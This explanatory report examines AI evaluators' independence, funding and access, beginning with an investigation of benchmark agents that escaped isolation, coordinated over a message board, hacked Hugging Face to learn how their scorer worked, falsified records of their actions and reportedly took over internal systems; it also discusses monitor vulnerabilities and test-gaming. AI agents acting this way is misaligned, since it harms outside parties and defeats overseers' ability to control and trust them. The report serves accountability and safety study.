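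### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July, OpenAI was running a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another and from the internet. Some of them found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face.

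In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, tried to establish what the agents had done and why. They agreed on terms with OpenAI on 29 July and spent six days at its offices. They took no fee, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis.

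OpenAI originally offered the investigators two days. It first gave them about 285 transcripts of what each agent thought and did, selected by searching for signs of intrusion. That selection could have made the agents look more uniformly hostile than they were. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and eventually gave them almost 1,200 transcripts, found by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators also received about 1.2 million entries from the board and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They revised their report substantially after each return.

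The outside evaluators couldn't question the internal research model responsible for about 95% of the activity because OpenAI had cut off access to it, including for its own researchers. The publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the rest.

To check whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the check was not fully independent, but hiding an important group of agents would have required consistent changes to both.

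About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents active on the board once the attack was under way, over 90% quickly joined it.

The agents were trying to pass tests that many of them could not pass honestly. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be broken into through the intended weakness. Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents found a universal way to produce the hidden codes within four hours. But they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any code obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how they had obtained the codes.

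Many agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. At least a fifth of the agents studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, but the ones the investigators found were all small, obvious tests. The agents almost always aimed to fool the scorer and rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

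### What OpenAI's own report adds

OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day as the investigators' 91-page one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI calls agents looking up solutions online a primary driver of the attack. The investigators thought that learning about the scorer mattered more than stealing answers. The disagreement is partly one of emphasis, since OpenAI also writes that many agents continued the attack days after they had the correct code. But it matters for prevention, because hiding the answers may stop an agent that is searching for them but won't stop one that is trying to learn how the scorer works.

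OpenAI also covers several matters outside the investigators' remit. One of its teams saw an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related server failure in July did not know how significant that sighting was. OpenAI's systems for monitoring agents' reasoning were not running on these tests, but it estimates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also found that unauthorised communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model.

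These admissions are fairly credible because they embarrass OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) put the missed warnings in its headline. OpenAI also had outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, check its key findings. But Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not verify it. Their work supports the account of how the agents behaved, but not OpenAI's explanation of why its safeguards failed or its claim that better monitoring would have caught the agents.

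The Decoder reports that after the attack, METR called for investigations into what drives such misbehaviour and how training produces it. The August investigation dealt with the agents' reasons but left out their training. Some readers on the forum LessWrong were scathing about the investigation's limits. One, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, complained that the investigators could not cover the rest of the agents' activity, including their takeover of OpenAI's own systems. Another thought the work was limited but much better than having only the company's version. Both are right, because the investigation gave the public its only independent check on the agents' reasoning, but the questions the investigators could not ask matter more for preventing another attack.

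The investigators could not have read all the material themselves in six days, so they also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. The model wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. Wijk and colleagues found no case of lying, but they are not confident they would have noticed.

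The attack also partly tests the Frontier Risk Report's conclusions. The agents pursued a project of their own for 11 days before a security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and OpenAI began shutting down the test runs that day. This was not a rogue deployment in METR's sense, because OpenAI had launched the agents. But it fits METR's view that agents could start something unauthorised but could not keep it going if the company was determined to stop them, and it shows how much damage they can do before the company starts investigating.

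### Scientific limits

A model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public version of ChatGPT. Evaluators who tested the bare model would therefore greatly overestimate the danger from ChatGPT, but if they tested only ChatGPT, they would miss the danger inside OpenAI, where the attack happened.

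Testing also can't prove that a model is safe. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in every 10,000 tasks. A tester who runs 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Even after 3,000 tasks without a disaster, the tester could be 95% confident only that the rate is below about one in 1,000. If people gave the model a million tasks a day, a rate just below that limit would mean nearly 1,000 disasters daily. These calculations assume that the test resembles real use and that the model behaves the same way when someone is testing it.

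Tests of a model's intentions are even less reliable than tests of its abilities. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), writing for herself rather than METR, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. METR gave such benchmarks little weight in the Frontier Risk Report. Its alternative, counting real incidents, misses any that go unnoticed or undisclosed.

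Even with good access, evaluators have to use judgment. In the November study of Anthropic, METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the speed-up, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about it. There are also too few people to do the work. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said it struggles to hire enough researchers.

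### Which decisions outside findings have changed

Clear examples of outside investigations changing a company's practices are hard to find. OpenAI made large changes after the Hugging Face attack. It now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning in all training and evaluation where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. When one of the most serious alerts goes off, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. But OpenAI attributes its new safeguards to the attack and to the abilities of its next model, Astra. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says only that the METR and Redwood assessment "informed its own analysis". OpenAI had also paused some training before the investigators published.

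METR's conclusion about Anthropic's threshold bears on when the company should have certain safeguards in place. 80,000 Hours describes the threshold as the point where AI helps Anthropic make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its AI development. If its July models had already crossed the threshold, those measures were due earlier than Anthropic thought, which is a strong reason for it to act sooner but not evidence that it did.

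Companies may also act on private findings without telling anyone. Anthropic learned from the three-week exercise that a person could fool its monitors, and it had good reason to fix them quietly. Companies that make quiet fixes have little incentive to credit the evaluator, so the public record probably understates evaluators' influence.

Their effect on access and public debate is easier to see. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access", after a year of more limited reviews. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), METR's president told a subcommittee about the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents across the industry. METR can investigate only companies that give it access, but the senators can propose laws that bind every developer.

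## Who decides what evaluators may see and publish

An evaluator that works by invitation can lose its access if a developer dislikes its reports and stops cooperating. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 risk assessments from March 2023 to September 2026, and the developer cooperated in 19 of them. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers whose models anyone can download.

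### What a harsh finding costs

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an evaluator has found something damaging about a company, and that publishing it carries a 30% chance of ending the evaluator's access. With access, the evaluator expects to write eight more reports on the company, each worth 1 to the public. Publishing therefore carries an expected loss of 30% of 8, or 2.4, and benefits the public on balance only if the finding is worth more than that. An honest evaluator that cares only about the public would hold back a finding worth 2, as much as two ordinary reports. If its access were guaranteed, publishing would put no future reports at risk, and the evaluator could publish anything worth knowing.

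The threshold rises as the evaluator becomes more useful. With 20 future reports at stake, it would be 6. It also rises if other companies are watching, because the evaluator then risks losing access to them too.

Softening a finding is more tempting than burying it. Suppose a milder version keeps 60% of the finding's value and carries a 5% risk, for an expected loss of 0.4. The evaluator would then publish the full version only if the finding were worth more than 5, and would soften anything worth between about 0.7 and 5. Readers would have no way of telling that a finding had been softened.

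The example probably overstates the pressure. If an evaluator always holds back its harshest findings, its future reports are worth less than 1 each, so it has less reason to protect them. Dropping an evaluator it has publicly praised also hurts a company. If that deterred companies enough to cut the risk from 30% to 5%, the threshold for publishing the full finding rather than nothing would drop to 0.4.

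### What METR admits about its pilot

METR described this pressure in a footnote to its Frontier Risk Report, writing that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Because companies could drop out quietly, readers would not know if a fifth company had joined and then left.

The companies could also remove or disguise any confidential information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. Some details that supported its main claims were removed without a note. METR left out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

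A good editor would cut a weak and irrelevant claim anyway. Avoiding comparisons harms readers more, because legislators and customers often want to know which company is the most careless, and a company that came last would have a strong reason to improve.

METR and Redwood faced the same pressure when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face. They changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report after feedback from OpenAI, according to a Reuters story in The Indian Express. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that their worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they wrote, edited and redacted the report.

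METR's terms with AI companies have improved a lot. In an early statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR described its work with companies as informal pilots and said it had no formal access commitments. Later agreements required METR to submit some reports for approval. In the 2026 pilot, the companies received only a courtesy draft of the public report, a week before publication.

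Confidentiality also limits what evaluators say outside their reports. Under its policy as of February 2026, METR tells staff to base their comments about developers on public information and to avoid sweeping judgments of any one company. It also warns them against confirming that METR lacks access to something, since people could work out what it does have. These precautions against leaks are sensible, but they mean that the outsiders who know most about a company are among the least free to talk about it, and may find it awkward to reveal that the company has refused them access.

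### Embedded evaluators and the open letter

On 12 September 2026, in his essay calling for slower AI development, Amodei proposed that developers let evaluators work inside their companies and publish key findings "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence".

An embedded evaluator has access close to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that these evaluators can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about how to build and release it, and talk directly to staff. They can therefore check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, which nobody can do by testing a finished model. The company also acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

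On 18 September, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic would pay for Accenture's work directly, although it said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

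Accenture and Anthropic had also run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A harsh report could therefore lose Accenture sales unrelated to safety, as well as its access as an evaluator. In the invented example, the risk to sales would raise the threshold for publishing.

That same day, more than 100 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on what makes an evaluator independent. It later passed 200 signatures. The letter set minimum conditions, quoted in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper: frontier developers should not own or govern an evaluator or have "other significant commercial business" with it, and the evaluator should accept no payment or other reward that depends on its findings. The letter also asked for evaluators to have broad access, control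 over their findings and protection from retaliation.

Accenture appears to fail the condition about other business. METR comes closer to meeting the conditions because it takes no payment from developers. But a company can reward evaluators for favourable findings by giving them more access, so the condition about rewards is hard for any evaluator to meet while companies can withdraw access at will.

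### The fight over publication

As late as 5 October, despite the promises of editorial freedom, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish, two unnamed people told Reuters, according to The Indian Express. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having their employees observe evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

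Both measures would reduce leaks. But staff will say less to an evaluator if a colleague is in the room, and an evaluator confined to one developer can't compare that developer with others and depends on it more heavily.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that when it already knew the evaluators, it had told them they controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

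The difference between redaction and approval can be small in practice. Reuters saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a company counts as confidential, the company can use such a clause to block almost any finding. The evaluator's freedom to publish therefore depends mainly on how narrowly the contract defines confidential information.

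Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who now runs an AI evaluation company, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if nobody tells them so.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, OpenAI accused them of mishandling confidential information, including by passing some to an outside AI safety organisation. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation. The Wall Street Journal did not link the dismissals to that work.

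The three safety researchers OpenAI fired published a letter to its directors and safety bodies, and Boston 25 News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes their side. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him he was fired over how he communicated with METR, without giving details, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

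OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that an investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, and said the company was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

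OpenAI did not explain what the further breach was, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Zvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, noted that most people outside the company who discussed the case believed the researchers. These outsiders judged mainly by OpenAI's past conduct, which is a reason for suspicion but not evidence about these three people.

The dismissals could make evaluators' work harder even if OpenAI was entirely justified in making them. An employee who notices that an evaluator has incomplete data now has to consider whether saying so could end their career. In the Hugging Face investigation, the investigators had to point out gaps in the data themselves. Clear written rules on what staff may share would protect both the company's secrets and the employees who help evaluators.

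### The agreement of 15 October

On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and let evaluators be open about limits on their access. A day later, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and the French technology site Clubic set out the three tiers that Anthropic is developing:

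| Tier | What the evaluator sees | What it may publish | Who was there in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | What Anthropic provides for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | Its findings, without approval but subject to redactions | Nobody named |
| Third | Roughly what an employee on a risk team sees | Much the same as the second tier | METR |

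Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only within narrow categories set in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

METR's staff cannot see customer data, legally privileged communications or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic was especially worried that architectural details would leak, because evaluators may also work with its rivals. It says it will generally try to share these details, after internal approval, when an assessment really needs them. It encourages its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on alignment. In return, the team's six members are bound by confidentiality agreements, and METR's other researchers, including those on other projects with Anthropic, cannot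 see their work.

Anthropic's arrangements only partly meet the standards in its own announcement, where it wrote that evaluators need to be independent and should hold no equity in the company they assess. Clubic adds that evaluators should not depend financially on that company, and points out that Anthropic nevertheless pays Accenture.

These are the strongest publication rights any developer is known to have given METR. The most important is the right to challenge redactions in public, because it makes an excessive redaction embarrassing for the company and so gives METR bargaining power. But none of the reported terms stops Anthropic from ending the arrangement, so the threshold in the invented example is lower, though not zero.

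Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio, which is in the lowest tier, more access and more freedom to publish after SecureBio had reviewed the section on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It is reasonable to give newcomers less at first, so that Anthropic can check that they are competent and can keep secrets. But this also puts pressure on SecureBio, which has to write its findings before Anthropic decides whether to relax those limits.

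Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that financial regulators station inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for the government, and a bank can't replace them with others it prefers, whereas Anthropic chooses its evaluators and decides which tier they belong in.

### What has come out since

METR's *Updates* lists three relevant publications between the agreement and early November. The first was the review of Anthropic's section on misalignment that relied on a single document. Two days later, on 22 October, METR described a three-week exercise at OpenAI in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee attacked the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found "a number of novel vulnerabilities". The work may have begun before the dismissals, but OpenAI at least let METR disclose that the system had vulnerabilities.

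The third was the November review of Anthropic's section on automated research, which accompanied METR's 11-week study of the company. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that this work began well before the embedded evaluation and was separate from it. None of the three therefore seems to be the embedded team's work, and no difficult case had yet tested the October terms.

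The November study had looser rules on secrecy. METR said that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether important findings depended on it. McCandlish conceded that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He repeated Anthropic's argument that the redacted details could help other developers go faster, and added that they were also commercially sensitive.

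Not wanting to speed up a race is a good reason for secrecy, but secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead, and readers can't tell which mattered more. According to Zvi, the missing material included METR's analysis of what might slow progress, so outsiders can't judge how long the acceleration could last. Infobae reports that METR thought the public had to rely on METR's judgment more than was ideal.

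METR has developed a way to judge whether a company's redactions are justified. When it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the full text and assessed how much the company had removed, whether its stated reasons were convincing, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing parts were material. This is a check on unnecessary secrecy, but readers still can't see the redacted evidence and have to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

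Cotra argues that trusting evaluators is not enough while the science is so young. An auditor can give a useful verdict without publishing the accounts if the profession has agreed on how to assess them. AI safety has no such agreement yet, so other researchers need to see the evidence, both to find mistakes and to work out what the standards should be. Her argument is persuasive for results about how models behave, but weaker for details of training methods, because publishing those could do the harm that McCandlish described.

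OpenAI has moved more slowly than Anthropic. It had still not presented a plan for embedded evaluators as of mid-October, according to *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* (Tom's Hardware). Its November agreements with METR and others covered only narrower work.

### The argument that evaluation does harm

Some campaigners think better terms for evaluators are the wrong goal. An adviser to ControlAI, which lobbies for a ban on superintelligence, has argued that outside evaluation is harmful and deserves no more money or attention.

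The adviser's argument starts from Apollo Research's own account of how evaluations reduce risk, which assumed that regulations would require independent audits and action when the results were worrying. He replies that no such regulations exist and that, as far as he knows, no outside evaluation has ever forced a company to delay or restrict a model. Meanwhile, evaluators attract staff and donations that could have gone into campaigning for the missing laws.

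He also thinks evaluation puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Leading scientists have warned that AI could cause human extinction, though they disagree widely about how likely this is. In his view, companies should therefore have to prove their research is safe before they continue. Evaluators instead let development continue until someone shows that a particular model is dangerous. Even a clean result proves little, since the UK's AI Security Institute says its tests are not meant to certify any system as safe.

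Finally, he denies that evaluators are independent. Companies decide who gets access, when, and under what confidentiality terms. He quotes Beth Barnes as saying that METR's early work was not meaningful oversight, because its agreements gave it no formal authority to alert anyone. He also says insiders have told him they can't criticise the companies publicly without losing access.

Critics of the essay replied that relevant laws do exist, including the EU's AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and that evaluators' work helped to pass and implement them. This corrects an overstatement, but much of the objection still holds. California's law, for example, falls far short of requiring companies to stop when an outsider finds danger. The essay's claim that no evaluation has forced a company to act also remains hard to refute, because clear cases are scarce.

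A better reply is that legislators can more easily require audits if competent auditors already exist. One critic compared this with American drug regulation, where companies could once sell almost anything. It took decades of weaker laws and a public scandal before Congress made them prove that new drugs were safe and effective. The comparison also supports the adviser, because campaigning and public anger were a large part of why Congress acted. But evaluators can supply the facts that people get angry about. METR's president could describe the Hugging Face attack to senators in detail because METR had investigated it.

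The dispute about the burden of proof is partly about what is politically possible. The critic agreed that companies should be much more cautious, but doubted that governments would order a pause and wanted to prepare for regulation that governments might accept. That preparation will seem a waste of scarce time to anyone who thinks a ban is achievable within a few years, but people who think it isn't will want working evaluators in the meantime.

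Another reader worried that officials become complacent when evaluators report that a model cannot yet cause a catastrophe. This could well happen, but if an evaluator published only alarming results, people would soon stop trusting it and its warnings would be of little use.

The adviser has a stake in the question, since he recommends that donors support ControlAI instead. But his point about access is correct, and METR's account of its pilot confirms much of it.

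### People who move between companies and evaluators

The adviser also cites people's careers in his case against independence. He points to Barnes, who came from the industry, and to two of Apollo's founders, who left for Goodfire, a startup that studies the inner workings of AI models. The UK AI Security Institute's chief technology officer used to lead a team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

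He gives three reasons to worry about this. People who have worked in the same places tend to look for the same problems and overlook the same ones. Evaluators may want their judgments to seem reasonable to friends at the companies. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer also has a personal reason not to offend it, even if their current employer takes no industry money.

The Standard reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who is no ally of ControlAI, has also questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors. METR refuses money from AI companies and their executives, but friendships and careers can influence people too.

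The main defence of such moves is that few people know how frontier models work, and most of them learned it at a developer. Financial regulators hire from Wall Street for the same reason. Former employees also know which records to ask for and which reassuring answers to doubt. Critics of the essay also argued that judging evaluators by particular decisions is fairer than judging them by their old jobs.

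METR's published decisions are mixed evidence. It avoided comparing companies in its pilot, but in November it publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the July models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. Zvi quotes Cotra as going further and saying that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that its reviews grade the information a company provides and the quality of the company's reasoning separately from whether METR agrees with the conclusion. METR can therefore accept that a risk is low and still criticise the company for failing to show it.

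The direction in which people move between developers and evaluators matters too. An evaluator's employee who hopes to join a developer next year has a great deal to gain by pleasing it, while one who has left a developer for good and holds no shares in it has little. Neither readers nor the evaluator's managers are likely to know about such hopes.

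## Who pays for AI safety nonprofits

Most AI safety nonprofits have little to sell, so they depend on grants and donations. A few rich donors supply much of the money, and several of them also own shares in the companies the nonprofits monitor.

### The main donors

The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a way for Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, to give away his fortune through their foundation, Good Ventures. An Associated Press story carried by KSL puts its giving at more than $8 billion since 2014, including grants for global health and animal welfare. A comparison in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* implies a total of about $4 billion by March 2026, so the two figures seem to count different things. AI safety's share is much smaller.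 The funding overview that put the field's spending at $9 million in 2017 estimated that Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023.

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped found Skype, gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund asks several advisers how much good each applicant would do with each extra dollar, and software turns their answers into proposed grants. An applicant can therefore get money because one adviser strongly believes in it, even if the others don't.

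Other money comes from cryptocurrency, older foundations, governments and the developers themselves:

| Funder | Where the money comes from | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mostly Moskovitz's Facebook fortune | About $46 million for AI safety in 2023 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Mostly Tallinn | About $34 million in its 2025 round |
| Future of Life Institute | A gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum | About $665 million in 2021 |
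| Humanity AI | Ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur | $500 million over five years, announced in October 2025 |
| The Alignment Project | The UK and Canadian governments, Anthropic, Amazon and charities | £15 million at its launch in July 2025 |
| AI Safety Fund | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and charitable donors | More than $10 million at its launch in October 2023 |

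These figures cover different periods, so they can't be added up. Humanity AI mostly supports work on jobs, education, democracy and rights, while Tallinn and Coefficient pay for much of the work on catastrophic risks.

A single large grant, like those to Redwood Research and Epoch AI, makes planning easier, but the organisation has a great deal to lose if the donor changes its mind.

### What the collapse of FTX did

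In early 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the Future Fund, a charitable programme. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and had committed about $160 million by September. Its staff resigned on 10 November, writing that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promises. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

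Some FTX grantees had hired people or signed leases expecting money that never came. Others had received their grants but might have to return them, because a bankrupt company's creditors can often recover gifts it made before it collapsed, even from charities that did nothing wrong. Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity that then housed 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, paid back $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began, said it would return $1.25 million. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that FTX's new managers were investigating $6.5 million paid to the Center for AI Safety.

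Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply to it instead. This rescued some projects but made the field more dependent on Moskovitz. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal-welfare charity, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. Avoiding that reliance is hard when one funder is much bigger than the rest.

### What Anthropic's listing adds

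Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The company, its founders and its staff had all promised part of their shares to charity. The terms of these pledges below combine the Associated Press's account with TechCrunch's reading of the company's filing, as relayed in UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*.

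| Commitment | Terms | Estimated value | Who chooses the recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | The seven founders will give away 80% of their equity, but the pledge is not legally binding | $112 billion at the offer price of $83 a share | Each founder |
| Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic sets aside 5% of its shares, nearly 850 million | $80 billion at about $95 a share | Anthropic |
| Employees' pledges | Staff promise shares to causes they choose | $23 billion | Each employee |
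| Matching | Anthropic adds three shares for each one from longer-serving staff and one for each from newer staff, and has reserved over 550 million for pledges made before 30 September | $53 billion | Anthropic adds to the gifts employees choose |

The $156 billion in the UA.News headline is the sum of the last three rows and excludes the founders' pledge. At $95 a share, that pledge would be worth about $128 billion, bringing the total to around $284 billion, more than 30 times what Coefficient has given to all causes since 2014. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations.

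Matching gives individual employees a lot of influence. An early employee who gives $1 million can bring a charity $4 million, including the match. About half of Anthropic's employees take part, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. If TechCrunch's estimates are right, the company will add about $2.30 for every dollar its staff have pledged, which implies that roughly two-thirds of the pledged money comes from early employees, who qualify for a higher matching rate.

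The Public Benefit Fund is less independent than its name suggests. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* describes it as a company wholly owned by Anthropic. The fund may not spend its shares on lobbying or political giving. The News' *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund* reported that the fund still needed shareholders' approval when Anthropic announced it in October. At that time, Anthropic had not yet explained who would govern the fund.

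Anthropic's board can also give the fund another 2% of the company's shares each time the valuation rises by half. At the first such increase, to $124.50 a share, the fund's stake would grow from 5% to 7%, and its value would more than double while the share price rose by only 50%. Anyone running the fund would have a charitable reason to want Anthropic to grow quickly, much as the OpenAI Foundation's directors do.

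Charities may wait years for much of this money. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some gifts will go into donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction but let them recommend charities later. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Some donors may give to malaria prevention or animal welfare rather than AI safety. A fall in Anthropic's share price would also reduce every figure in the table.

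Even a small part of the money could change AI safety. If the founders gave 1% of their pledge to AI safety over ten years, that would be $112 million a year, more than twice what Open Philanthropy spent on it in 2023.

### Is Anthropic's leadership the "sole funder"?

Five days after the listing, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* claimed that Anthropic's leadership had built most of the AI safety field and "is roughly its sole funder". It argued that groups hesitate to criticise the company for fear of losing grants or jobs.

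The Center is a party to this dispute. It led the MisAnthropic Statement, a public attack on Anthropic published the day before the listing. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised Anthropic's rival xAI, and Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* lists an xAI co-founder among the statement's signatories.

Taken literally, the claim is wrong. Moskovitz's fortune came from Facebook, Tallinn's first fortune from Skype, and the huge gift to the Future of Life Institute from cryptocurrency. METR lists the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, an initiative housed at TED and the UK's AI Security Institute among its supporters, and it refuses all gifts from Anthropic's staff. The Center for AI Safety's own funding is also evidence against the claim. Open Philanthropy's grant records show more than $9 million in general support for the Center in 2022 and 2023, when Anthropic's founders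 could hardly sell any shares. Anthropic first let employees sell shares on a large scale in February 2026, when it allowed sales of up to $6 billion.

Three early investors in Anthropic, none of them part of its leadership, fund organisations that have together supported a large part of the field. Jaan Tallinn funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Dustin Moskovitz funds Coefficient Giving, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, funds Schmidt Sciences. Tallinn led Anthropic's first big investment round, which raised $124 million in May 2021, and the other investors included Moskovitz and Schmidt.

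Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into an unnamed nonprofit in early 2025. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* cites Forbes as saying the stake was at most 0.8% of the company. If they still held that much at the listing, it was worth up to $12 billion, more than the $10.1 billion of total assets in Good Ventures' latest available tax return. The stake could be far smaller, but the largest funder of AI safety outside the AI companies quite possibly now depends as much on Anthropic's success as on Facebook's.

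People who shaped Open Philanthropy's views on AI have also gone to work at Anthropic and at METR, the evaluator that reviews it. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy before he joined Anthropic. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes leaving the team that studied how much the funder should worry about AI, and joining Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote that team's best-known forecast of when powerful AI would arrive, now works at METR.

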